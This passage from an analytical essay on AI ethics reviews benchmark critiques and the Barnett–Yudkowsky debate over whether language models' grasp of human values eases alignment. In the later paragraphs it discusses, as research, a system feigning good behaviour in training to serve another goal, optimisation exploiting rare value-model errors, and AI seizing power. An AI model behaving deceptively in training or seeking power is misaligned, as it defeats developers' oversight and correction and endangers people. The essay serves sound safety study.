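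LaCroix and Luccioni use this disagreement to argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. Calling a system ethical because it scores well on the Moral Machine data requires assuming that moral facts exist and that the players' answers are a good guide to them. They add that, even if moral facts exist, a benchmark will miss rare situations in which mistakes do serious harm. Their argument is persuasive against a company that uses such a score to advertise its product as ethical. It doesn't count against attempts like Pijkeren's to predict people's answers. LaCroix and Luccioni allow that there may be facts about social conventions, and a researcher can measure how well a network predicts those.

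### The dispute over GPT-4 and human values

Language models' success at answering moral questions has caused a separate argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people, have long argued that such systems are harder to make safe because human values are complex. In a 2007 parable, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the device hurls her out. The wish left out most of what the person cared about, such as her arriving alive and unhurt. Soares similarly warned in *The Value Learning Problem* (2016) that a machine will do what its program specifies, which may not match what people intended.

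In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Barnett distinguished between understanding human values, caring about them, and providing a function others can use to judge how good an outcome is. Barnett argued that MIRI's writings treated providing this function as a hard problem in its own right, but did not claim that the researchers had expected AI systems to be unable to understand human values. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a verdict about as sensible as an ordinary person's. If so, developers don't have to write down everything people value. They can build a system that consults the model, and the instruction to consult it is short even if the model is complicated.

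MIRI's own documents give Barnett some support. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form. But the same document also supports the other side, because MIRI argued in it that a system clever enough to work out what its designers want will not necessarily pursue it. People know that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

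Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought predicting human approval would be hard for a sufficiently capable system. In his view, the complexity of values matters because developers have to get all of it into a system's goals, not just its predictions. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use the bearings if anyone could build it, but rough bearings were never the main obstacle.

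MIRI's defenders add that almost any training will tend to correct false beliefs, because a system that is wrong about chemistry or psychology will fail at many tasks. They say bad preferences aren't corrected this way, because a system that doesn't care about human welfare can be just as good at chemistry. Barnett's defenders answer that developers can penalise bad behaviour as well as bad predictions. For example, they will correct a model that learns never to lie, even to protect someone from a murderer. MIRI's defenders reply that a system with some other goal might behave well in training because it expects good behaviour to serve that goal, and developers would reward it just as they would a system that really cared.

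The two sides also disagree about how much a usable function would help. One of Barnett's critics pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is an equally short instruction and solves nothing. Others replied that a stranger is slow to consult and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and have access to all its information.

A concept can also be accurate enough for prediction but fail under strong optimisation, when a system searches a huge number of possibilities for the highest-scoring one. Suppose a model rates outcomes correctly except for one in 1,000, which people would find appalling but the model rates above everything else. A test on 400 random outcomes has a 67% chance of including no such error, so the model may well look perfect. But if a planning program uses the model to pick the best of 10,000 outcomes, about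 ten of them will be such errors on average, and the program will almost certainly choose one. Models do make errors of this sort. Firestone describes an image classifier that classified a slightly altered daisy as a jaguar, and GPT-4o-mini's rating of the campaign for prisoners hardly changed when the prisoners were instead described as rightfully convicted.

A less extreme search would reduce the danger. If the program chose at random from the 1,000 highest-rated outcomes, it would pick one of the ten errors only 1% of the time, though it would usually miss the best outcome. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a more general reason for hope: image classifiers make mistakes that people wouldn't, yet may be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those in their training data. The essay is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI systems with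 strange motivations could be safe, but it describes relying on such systems to reject opportunities to seize power, once they are smarter than people, as extremely dangerous.

If networks persistently failed to predict people's judgements of fairness, Barnett's argument would lose its main premise for those judgements, because nobody would have a function that evaluates fairness as people do. Yudkowsky's argument would be largely unaffected, because he expects a sufficiently capable system to predict human judgements. He could attribute the failure to the limits of the networks researchers had tried.
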